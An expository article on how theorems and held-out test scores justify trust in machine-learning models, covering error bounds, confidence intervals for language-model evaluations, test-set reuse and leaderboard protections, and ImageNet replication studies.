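# Theoretical guarantees and benchmark performance as grounds for trusting learned models

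## What does it mean for a learned model to be reliable?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result is a learned model, a function from inputs (an email, a chest X-ray, a question) to outputs (a label, a number, a paragraph of text). A large model may contain billions of numerical settings learned from data, and no one can confirm that it works by reading through them. People who want to rely on such a model therefore need other evidence. Some of it consists of theorems that limit how often a model will err if certain assumptions hold, but most of it in practice consists of test results. Computer scientists, statisticians, safety engineers and philosophers disagree about how far either kind of evidence justifies trust, and their dispute is hard to follow without knowing that "reliable" has more than one meaning.

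### Measuring error

A spam filter illustrates the basic quantities, and *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan, 2024), a survey for philosophers, uses the same example. Suppose an email provider collects 10,000 messages and pays people to mark each one as spam or legitimate. A learning program receives 8,000 of them and adjusts a filter's settings to make its answers match the human labels as closely as possible. The program measures agreement with a loss, a rule that assigns a penalty to each answer. The simplest loss assigns 0 to a correct label and 1 to a wrong one. A provider who thinks losing a job offer is worse than seeing an unwanted advertisement might assign 10 to blocking a legitimate message and 1 to letting spam through, which would give the same filter a different score.

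The other 2,000 messages form a held-out test set, which the learning program never sees. If the finished filter mislabels 40 of them, its empirical error on that set, under the plain loss, is 40/2,000, or 2 per cent. In general, for a model f, a loss ℓ and n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The provider already knows the right labels for those 2,000 messages, though, and cares about mail that has not arrived yet. To speak about that mail, the theory assumes a data distribution: a source of messages, with a probability for each possible message and label. The filter's expected error is its average loss over the whole source,

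R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is a random message from the source, Y its label, and E the average. No one can compute this number, because no one has the distribution. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, it is the performance one would see with infinitely many examples, and the empirical error serves as an estimate of it.

Errors on the training messages would be a poor estimate of errors on new ones. A program that stored all 8,000 with their labels and called everything else legitimate would make no errors on them, but it would let new spam through. Testing on fresh messages would catch this failure, but the results are useful only if those messages resemble the ones that come later. The standard theory therefore assumes that examples are i.i.d., meaning that they come independently from one unchanging distribution. Spam fits this assumption poorly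 because its senders reword their messages to get past filters.

### Three senses of "reliable"

A "reliable" model most commonly means one with low expected error. In this sense, a spam filter that mislabels 2 per cent of mail in the long run is more reliable than one that mislabels 5 per cent. But an average doesn't show where the errors fall. If a hospital sends 1 per cent of the mail, the filter could block all the hospital's messages and still have an error rate of 2 per cent.

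Learning theorists also speak of results that hold "with high probability", where the probability is over the random draw of the data. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, illustrates this with an urn containing a very large number of marbles of, say, ten kinds, in unknown proportions. The aim is to draw marbles at random until every kind has been seen, except perhaps some rare ones that together make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where S is the number of kinds and h sets how strict the requirement is. With S = 10 and h = 100, that comes to 2,921 draws, which succeed with a probability above 99 per cent whatever the proportions are. The 1 per cent is a share of the marbles in the urn, while the 99 per cent is a share of the samples that one might have drawn. Grote and colleagues stress that a guarantee of this kind holds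 only before the draw. Afterwards, the sample is either representative or it isn't, and the theorem can't be used to tell which.

In the strictest sense, a reliable model is correct on every input in a stated set. An email provider might promise, for example, that its spam filter never blocks a message from anyone in the user's address book. The promise allows no probability of error, so a single such blocked message breaks it. A filter can keep this promise and still sort all other mail very badly, or break it despite excellent average accuracy.

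All three senses appear together in Valiant's definition of learning a concept, which founded computational learning theory. Take the concept to be spam, and h again to be 100. Valiant requires that, with probability at least 99 per cent over the examples drawn, the learner produce a filter that misses at most 1 per cent of spam, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and never flags a legitimate message. To see how a learner could meet the last requirement, suppose spam is exactly the mail that satisfies a certain list of conditions, each a short "or" statement such as "contains a link or an attachment". The learner starts with every possible condition of that length and, for each spam message it receives, removes the conditions that the message fails. The true conditions always remain, because all spam satisfies them, so the learned list is at least as strict as the true one. The filter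 may therefore miss unusual spam, but it will never flag a legitimate message.

The guarantee depends on spam following an exact rule of the permitted form, which real spam almost certainly does not. Valiant allowed for a weaker definition, in which false alarms too need only be rare on average.

### Theorems and shared tests

Learning theory goes back to Soviet mathematicians of the 1960s. Its central early paper, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in English in 1971, dealt with the problem of judging many rules from one sample. For one rule chosen in advance, the share of errors in a large sample will usually be close to the rule's expected error. But a learner compares many rules and keeps the one that does best on the sample, and some will do well by luck. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found conditions under which the share of errors in a large enough sample is likely to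 be close to the expected error for every rule in a class at once. In 1984, Valiant added the requirement that the learner finish in a feasible number of steps.

Shared tests have a more practical origin. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of early AI research and heard many promises in return. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of an artificial visual system over one summer. After years of such disappointments and deep cuts in funding, the agency needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework, in which organisers publish a concrete problem with training data, hold back other data for testing, and score every entry the same way.

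Modern benchmarks descend from this arrangement. A benchmark has a task, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking of models. In MNIST, a famous early benchmark, the task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is the share of images labelled correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. The email provider's 2,000 held-out messages are a test but not a benchmark, because no one else trains on the same data and no table ranks the rival filters. The ranking matters because researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt puts more weight on the rankings than on the scores when he explains why benchmarks have worked.

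### Performance or guarantees

The best-known argument for judging models by testing them is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman, a statistician, complained that most statisticians of the time assumed a particular kind of equation had generated their data, then drew conclusions about the equation. If the equation described nature poorly, the conclusions could be wrong, and the usual checks of fit rarely revealed it. Breiman proposed treating nature as a black box and comparing its output with the model's output for the same case.

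Two projects from Breiman's years as a consultant illustrate this criterion. One tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables, using the first five years of data for training and the last two for testing. It failed because the final model raised too many false alarms. The other tried to tell whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint. Breiman trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes–no questions, on 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 more. It was right about 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The ozone failure perhaps better shows the value of such testing, since it led to the rejection of a model built with a great deal of data and effort.

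Breiman thought theory could be useful, and credited Vapnik's bounds with leading to support vector machines, then among the most accurate classifiers available. But he objected to preferring a model for its mathematics when another predicts better. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that the Lasso, now a standard statistical method for selecting the variables that matter, first appeared with little theory behind it, and that most of the theorems came after it had proved useful. They add that theoretical guarantees often rest on assumptions that no one can test and that routinely fail in practice. But they are also wary of experimental evidence, because results can depend on details of the set-up, and a field that relies on a few standard benchmarks may end up fitting its methods to them.

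David Donoho, another statistician, looks beyond the single test to the research community around it. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) credits rapid progress to shared data, shared code that others can rerun, and public challenge problems, which together let researchers quickly modify and improve existing work. This argument is mainly about how fast a field advances, but it bears indirectly on trust, because errors are more likely to be noticed in a result that anyone can rerun. Protein structure prediction is one example of this rapid progress. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed all earlier methods in a long-running public challenge.

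*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, takes the opposing position. It argues that safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure people or damage property or the environment, need performance guarantees, and that rising benchmark scores have not provided them. Carchidi uses "guarantee" to mean at least that the outputs are accurate for the intended use and that the same input gives the same output each time. The report's main example is Blocksworld, a test in which a program must plan how to restack blocks. In 2024 researchers at Arizona State University found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the standard problems but only 23.63 per cent of longer ones that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, an older type of planner, called symbolic, that works from explicit rules, solved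 every problem in both sets.

The o1-preview model is long out of date, and its scores don't indicate how well a model of late 2026 would do. Carchidi's contrast doesn't depend on those scores. Fast Downward's method ensures that its plans are correct for the problem as stated, and even a perfect score on a sample of problems would not establish that for a learned model. Carchidi accepts that symbolic systems keep their guarantees only in narrow, well-defined domains. A formal description of stacked blocks is about as well defined as a domain can be.

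The best image classifier cited in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) labels 97.0 per cent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. A common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet errors are counted per picture and safety failures are usually counted per hour of operation. But a car's camera takes many thousands of pictures an hour, so converting the units would hardly narrow the gap. The committee of US experts behind the report does not expect theorems to close it. Statistical guarantees that limit a model's loss exist, but according to the committee their assumptions fail in practice. Its proposals include backup sensors, components that signal their own uncertainty, and more benchmarks.

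One error in a billion is still a claim about average error, though a far stricter one than any image benchmark tests. Carchidi's examples of guaranteed performance are cars and airliners, which people trust because of engineering analysis, testing and long records of use, since no theorem covers a whole airliner. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, but they differ on how rare failures must be, under what range of conditions, and what sort of evidence could show that failures are that rare.

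### Being reliable and having evidence of it

Theorems and test scores are evidence about a model's reliability, but that reliability does not depend on whether anyone has the evidence. Suppose two providers own identical copies of the spam filter, and only one has run the test on 2,000 fresh messages. The copies are equally reliable because they will make the same mistakes on the same mail, but only the provider that ran the test has grounds for saying how reliable they are.

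Evidence can also mislead. A filter with an expected error of 3 per cent will occasionally mislabel only 40 messages in an unusually easy batch of 2,000. The chance is below one in a hundred, but a provider who drew that batch would have good evidence for the false conclusion that the error rate is about 2 per cent. If someone then discovered that the test messages had been among the training messages, the 2 per cent result would no longer support any conclusion, although the filter would not have changed. Likewise, proving that the filter never blocks anyone in the address book does not change the filter, only what its owner is entitled to believe about it.

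Some philosophers give the fact of reliability a larger role in justification, above all process reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. But a provider deciding whether to switch the filter on can judge whether it is reliable only from evidence, and the most readily available evidence is a count of 40 mistakes in 2,000 messages.

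## What does a score on held-out data guarantee?

A theorem of probability relates the spam filter's 40 mistakes in 2,000 messages to its expected error. Testing a model is therefore one way to get a guarantee, at least about its average error. The guarantee holds under conditions that the tester can partly control.

### The margin around one score

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The plain loss, which is always 0 or 1, is such a quantity. Take one model f, fixed before anyone draws the test items, and n items drawn independently from the data distribution. Then

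P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the chance that the empirical error misses the expected error by ε or more. To turn this into a margin of error, choose the risk δ of a misleading test that you will accept, set the right side equal to it and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The margin is √(3.69/20,000), or 1.4 percentage points, with 10,000 test items, and 4.3 points with 1,000. Because the margin is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as much data.

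The proof is short, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) uses its main step to derive a family of similar bounds. Let Δ be the expected error minus the empirical error. Since every loss lies between 0 and 1, the average of exp(λΔ) over all possible samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) for any positive λ. A non-negative quantity reaches t times its average with probability at most 1/t, so Δ reaches ε with probability at most exp(λ²/(8n) − λε). This expression is smallest when λ = 4nε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument applies when the empirical error exceeds the expected error, and adding the two probabilities gives the factor of 2.

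Hoeffding's margin allows for the most variable losses possible, those of a model that errs on half the items. For the spam filter the margin is 3.0 points, so the provider can put the expected error below about 5 per cent. The losses of a filter that errs on 2 per cent of mail vary much less, and Gorriz gives bounds that take this into account. If the provider wants only an upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.7 per cent, and the variance-aware formula in Gorriz's experiments gives about 2.9 per cent.

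Neither formula includes the model's size or training method, so the guarantee applies equally to a network with billions of settings and a three-line rule. This also means that the guarantee can't explain why a model performs well. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) objects that such a bound only attributes success on unseen data to success on held-out data, without explaining how the learner achieved either.

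### What the 95 per cent refers to

As with Valiant's urn, the probability in Hoeffding's inequality is over random draws of the sample. If 100 providers each test the same filter on their own random 2,000 messages and report the score plus or minus 3 points, then on average at least 95 of the intervals will contain the filter's expected error. But the theorem doesn't give the probability that one particular interval is correct.

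People often read a 95 per cent confidence interval as having a 95 per cent probability of containing the true error rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this reading fits a Bayesian credible interval instead. To compute one, the provider must first state how probable each error rate was before the test. If every rate was equally likely, 40 mistakes in 2,000 messages give a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies between about 1.5 and 2.7 per cent. Different prior beliefs would give a different interval, although with 2,000 messages the difference would usually be small. A confidence interval needs no prior, but its 95 per cent describes the testing procedure rather than this particular filter.

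### Many models on one test set

Suppose the provider tests k filters on the same messages and wants all k scores to be close to the truth. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The chance that any score is off by ε or more is therefore at most 2k exp(−2nε²), and the margin becomes √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n). For 1,000 filters and 10,000 messages, the margin is about 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a single filter. It grows slowly because it depends on k only through the logarithm.

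In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated that 257,397 models could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs with a 95 per cent chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. They assumed that every model had an accuracy of 75.6 per cent, the average of 66 real models, and calculated the chance of a larger error exactly instead of using Hoeffding's formula, which would allow only about 550 models.

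Even the larger number is conservative, because the union bound ignores any overlap between the models' mistakes. Two of the real models were typically both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the photographs, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. A sample that overstates one model's accuracy therefore tends to overstate the others' too. Mania and colleagues allowed for this and roughly quadrupled the number of models that the guarantee could cover.

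All these figures apply to a list of models fixed before anyone saw a score. Researchers usually design each model after seeing the previous one's score, which in theory can widen the margin far more.

### Three conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let a tester infer expected error from a score. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them. None is strictly necessary, but weakening any of them has drawbacks.

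A model's losses on test items are not independent if it has trained on those items. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains that results like Hoeffding's do not hold for training data. Training adjusts the model to all the items together, which makes its losses on them dependent. With weaker forms of dependence, the inference can still hold, but with wider error bounds. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on sealed-off data to reduce the risk that the models have already trained on it (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026).

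Setting labelled examples aside for testing also means they can't help to find a better model, as Grote and colleagues note. Cross-validation is a common way round this. The tester divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five models on four parts each, and tests each model on the part left out of its training. This uses every example for both training and testing. But any two of the five models share three-quarters of their training data, so the five results are not independent, and Gorriz shows that dividing the data into more parts need not add evidence.

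The i.i.d. condition requires the test items to be independent of one another and to come from the distribution the model will face in use. If they come from a different distribution, the theorem's guarantee applies only to that one. If they come from the right distribution but resemble one another, they carry less information than the same number of independent items. In the extreme case, 2,000 copies of one message test the filter only once. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention weaker assumptions that can sometimes suffice. A random sample from a definite population may be enough, as may sequential data whose statistical properties stay constant over time.

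The number of test questions needed depends on the conclusion to be drawn. A score of 90 per cent on 1,000 yes–no questions easily shows that a model beats guessing, but it isn't enough to distinguish the model from one that scores 91. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions such a comparison needs, which grows with 1/d², where d is the difference to be detected. With invented but plausible inputs, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when there is no difference. Detecting a 1.5-point difference would take nearly 3,900, and ruling out very rare failures takes far more.

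Miller's figure assumes that both models answer the same questions. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes some of the variation due to which questions were sampled. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third without adding any questions.

### A fixed list or a population of questions

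A model's "accuracy" on a benchmark can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in it. Hoeffding's inequality applies to generalised accuracy. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one run determines its benchmark accuracy exactly, so that figure needs no error bar.

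Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing such models, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model's inconsistency on each question. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, each divided by the number of questions. Asking each question many times and averaging the results removes almost all of the second part, which is two-thirds of the total, but reducing the first part requires more questions.

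Only the second part matters for benchmark accuracy, so the same data support a narrower interval. NIST compared both kinds of accuracy using results from 22 leading language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such cases, one model is better on these particular questions, but the evidence doesn't show that it would be better on another set of the same kind.

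NIST recommends a kind of statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. It gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions. It also shows differences that are lost in an average. For example, the tested models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but on the table problems their results varied more from one question to the next and were more consistent when a question was repeated. This difference matters to someone who can check answers by asking twice, because repetition exposes only inconsistent errors.

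Generalised accuracy requires a population of similar questions, which Miller acknowledges is hypothetical. Nobody drew the GPQA-Diamond questions at random from such a population. The interval therefore describes what would happen if the writers produced more questions in the same way, and any wider conclusion needs a separate argument.

### Error bars for language models

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). This interval is narrower than Hoeffding's, but it is approximate, and recent work has found two common situations in which it is much too narrow.

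The usual standard error can be too small when a test's questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was three times the usual one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled.

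Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

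A formula from survey sampling explains most of this. If each source supplies m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 7.7 for ten variants, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. That estimate comes from one small model, and other models and benchmarks will differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

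A test with very few sources can't show how much sources differ, so Qiu estimated ρ from other questions and widened the intervals to match. The widened intervals contained the true score 93 to 98 per cent of the time.

The other situation is a small test. Expert questions are expensive, and Bowyer and colleagues list benchmarks with as few as 15 problems. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time did so 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often on smaller tests. The failure is clearest at a perfect score. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets an interval of 100 per cent plus or minus zero, because p(1 − p) is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the interval Edwin Wilson devised in 1927. For 20 out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality,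 which holds for any number of items, gives 70 per cent.

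## Does a test set still count after it has been used many times?

The margins of error for a held-out score apply if the tester chose every model before seeing any results, but the email provider is unlikely to work that way. If a filter mislabels 40 of the 2,000 test messages, an engineer will probably change a setting, test again, and keep the change if the count falls to 36. The new setting may be better, or it may just happen to suit those 2,000 messages. After many rounds, the filter can fit the test messages closely even though it was never trained on them.

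This kind of reuse is adaptive because earlier results from the data influence what the engineer tests next on the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that researchers do the same when they tune settings, select input variables or decide when to stop training. In each case the model depends on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score.

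### The cost of reuse in the worst case

For k models fixed in advance and tested on n examples, the margin of error grows only with √(ln k / n). With 10,000 test messages, testing 10,000 filters instead of 1,000 raises the margin from 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

If each score influences the next filter, the union bound has to cover every filter the engineer might have tested, including those that would have followed from different scores. A score on n messages can take n + 1 values. Mania and colleagues note that k rounds of testing could therefore lead to as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) different filters. The logarithm of that number is about k ln n, so the margin grows roughly with √(k/n). For 1,000 rounds on 10,000 messages, the margin is 68 points, which makes the guarantee useless.

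Errors can grow at this rate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack by someone who never reads the messages. The attacker submits k lists of random labels, and about half of them score slightly above 50 per cent by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and, for each message, submits the label that most of them give. The vote combines many slight advantages into a larger one. With 10,000 messages, the final list will score about 57 per cent if the attacker starts with 1,000 random lists, and about 71 per cent with 10,000 lists. On any other messages, the same method will score only about 50 per cent.

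### A holdout set that analysts can reuse

Dwork and colleagues designed a method, Thresholdout, that limits how much an analyst can learn about the held-out data. The analyst may use the training set freely but can consult the holdout set only through a program. A query can be about any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a filter's error rate, and the program handles it as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
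2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus a small random amount, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also varies the threshold at random, so that an analyst can't work out the exact holdout average from queries near the boundary. The proof relies on differential privacy, a standard originally designed to protect people whose records are in a database. It requires that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any answer. An analyst who learns almost nothing about any single test message can't tailor a filter to those particular messages. The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that use up the budget grows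 at most quadratically.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and held out half of them. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that correlated best with the label in the training half, dropped those whose correlation did not reappear in the holdout half, and built a classifier that took a vote of the rest. When the analyst reused the holdout half in the ordinary way, the classifier scored over 63 per cent on both halves, though its true accuracy was 50 per cent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

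These experiments used looser settings than the proof allows. The simplest version of the theorem requires about 1.8 million held-out examples for 95 per cent confidence that an answer is within five points of the truth.

### The Ladder

A competition organiser has an easier task, because a public ranking needs only each participant's best score. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, compares each submission's error with the participant's best published error. If the new error is lower by more than a set step η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

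An error rate can fall by η at most 1/η times, and a participant learns very little from a submission that doesn't lower it by that much. Far fewer sequences of published scores are therefore possible, so the union bound has to cover far fewer models. With the best choice of η, the guaranteed margin for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test items is about 16 percentage points, compared with 68 for an ordinary leaderboard. For a million submissions, it is about 19. These guarantees are loose, but they hold however cleverly a participant chooses the submissions.

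In practice the Ladder did better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt simulated the random-label attack on 4,000 test labels, using a version of the Ladder that publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They then reran a real competition on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking differed from the official one by a few places near the top, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants can weaken this protection by opening several accounts, because the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

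### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine learning competitions, divides each test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. They see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. The gap between the two scores is therefore an estimate of how far participants have fitted their models to the public part.

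Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined the gap between public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked at the gap for all submissions and for the top tenth, and in the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy they checked whether it was larger than a random split would produce. One speech-recognition competition had 24,263 submissions but only 3,171 items in its public part. Its best submissions scored about one point higher on the private part than on the public part, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. In an insurance competition, the best submissions scored about one point higher on the public part.

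Five of the 34 had larger average gaps, but these had other problems. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had only 90 items in its public part, and a third had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Small gaps were more common than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as reasonable protection against it.

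They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle already limited how often participants could submit. Participants also knew that a hidden test would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to tune their models to the public score. But evidence from elsewhere supports their doubt. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, cite studies that found little or no overfitting from reuse on MNIST, on the reading test SQuAD and in the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings. They caution that most such studies concern classification, and that reuse may cause more overfitting in tasks where a model predicts a quantity.

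### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most public benchmarks have no private test data in reserve. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers had used both benchmarks intensively for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues took images from the original sources, gave annotators the original instructions, and tested a decade's worth of models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

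Every model did worse on the new test images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83 to 72 per cent. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest had to come from models being fitted to the old test images or from some difference between the old images and the new ones.

To separate these causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new images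 by the same number of points.

They thought the new images were probably harder, and showed how much the choice of images could change the scores. They recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the named object. A test set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to that of the original photographs, gave the drop of about 12 points. One with an average of 0.85 gave a drop of only 3 points, and one with 0.93 gave scores 2 points higher than the original test set. All three sets came from the same pool of photographs, and people had checked every label.

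The new test set was harder even though its selection frequency matched ImageNet's. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace this to noise in the matching. Only about ten people judged each photograph, so the measured frequency was often too high or too low. ImageNet's creators had already removed unclear photographs, whereas the new candidates came from raw search results and were generally less clear, so when a candidate seemed as clear as an ImageNet photograph, luck was more likely to be part of the reason.

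Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If you toss each coin ten times, a few fair ones will land heads every time and seem to match, but further tosses will show the difference. They measured each photograph again with 40 annotators, and the average frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they could not account for 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop. That remainder includes any effect of reusing the test set, along with the effects of any other differences between the two sets.

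### Why reuse did so little damage

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be following the Ladder without knowing it. If they use a benchmark only to check whether a new method clearly beats the best earlier one, they learn little from their failed attempts.

Mania and colleagues argue that overlap between models' mistakes helps when testing is adaptive, as it does when the models are fixed in advance. They prove that if the models are similar enough, the same test set allows the square of the usual number of adaptive rounds with the same margin. Models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar, so the effect doesn't depend on a human choosing each model.

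Recht and colleagues make the related suggestion that models reaching the test set may be of only a few kinds, because researchers train most of their models with similar algorithms on the same data and discard those that fit the training data poorly. The number of possible labels may matter too. When there are only two, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it rules out only one.

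Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations apply together. All of them depend on how people ordinarily develop models, so they give no reason to trust a score that someone has set out to raise by any means, as in the random-label attack.

### Rankings and absolute scores

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes from the replications that a model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. He therefore considers rankings, not scores, "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

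In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) put this thesis to a demanding test, using a dataset that differs greatly from ImageNet. They built it from noisy web data, matching only the number of images and classes. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years (six, by Freiesleben and Zezulka's count) from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar amount.

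Absolute scores can change a lot when a dataset is recreated. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) studied a recreation of ImageNet that selects web images by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on it. According to Shirali and Hardt, ImageNet's creators looked at the images when choosing them, which favoured simple, stereotypical examples of each class.

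Rankings don't always carry over, though. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) evaluated models with ImageNet accuracies between 57 and 83 per cent on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On several of these, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently lead to better results. Hardt's thesis therefore has better support for datasets built to compare methods than for the tasks that users care about.

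A perfectly stable ranking could help a hospital choose between two classifiers, but it wouldn't show whether the better one misreads 2 per cent of scans or 15 per cent, which the hospital also needs to know. Also, ImageNot ranks designs that the researchers retrained on each dataset, whereas a hospital would usually buy a model that is already trained.

### Models trained on web data

ImageNet comparisons were fair partly because everyone trained on the same images, but language models are trained on huge collections of web text that differ between developers and may include the test itself. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt now considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair.

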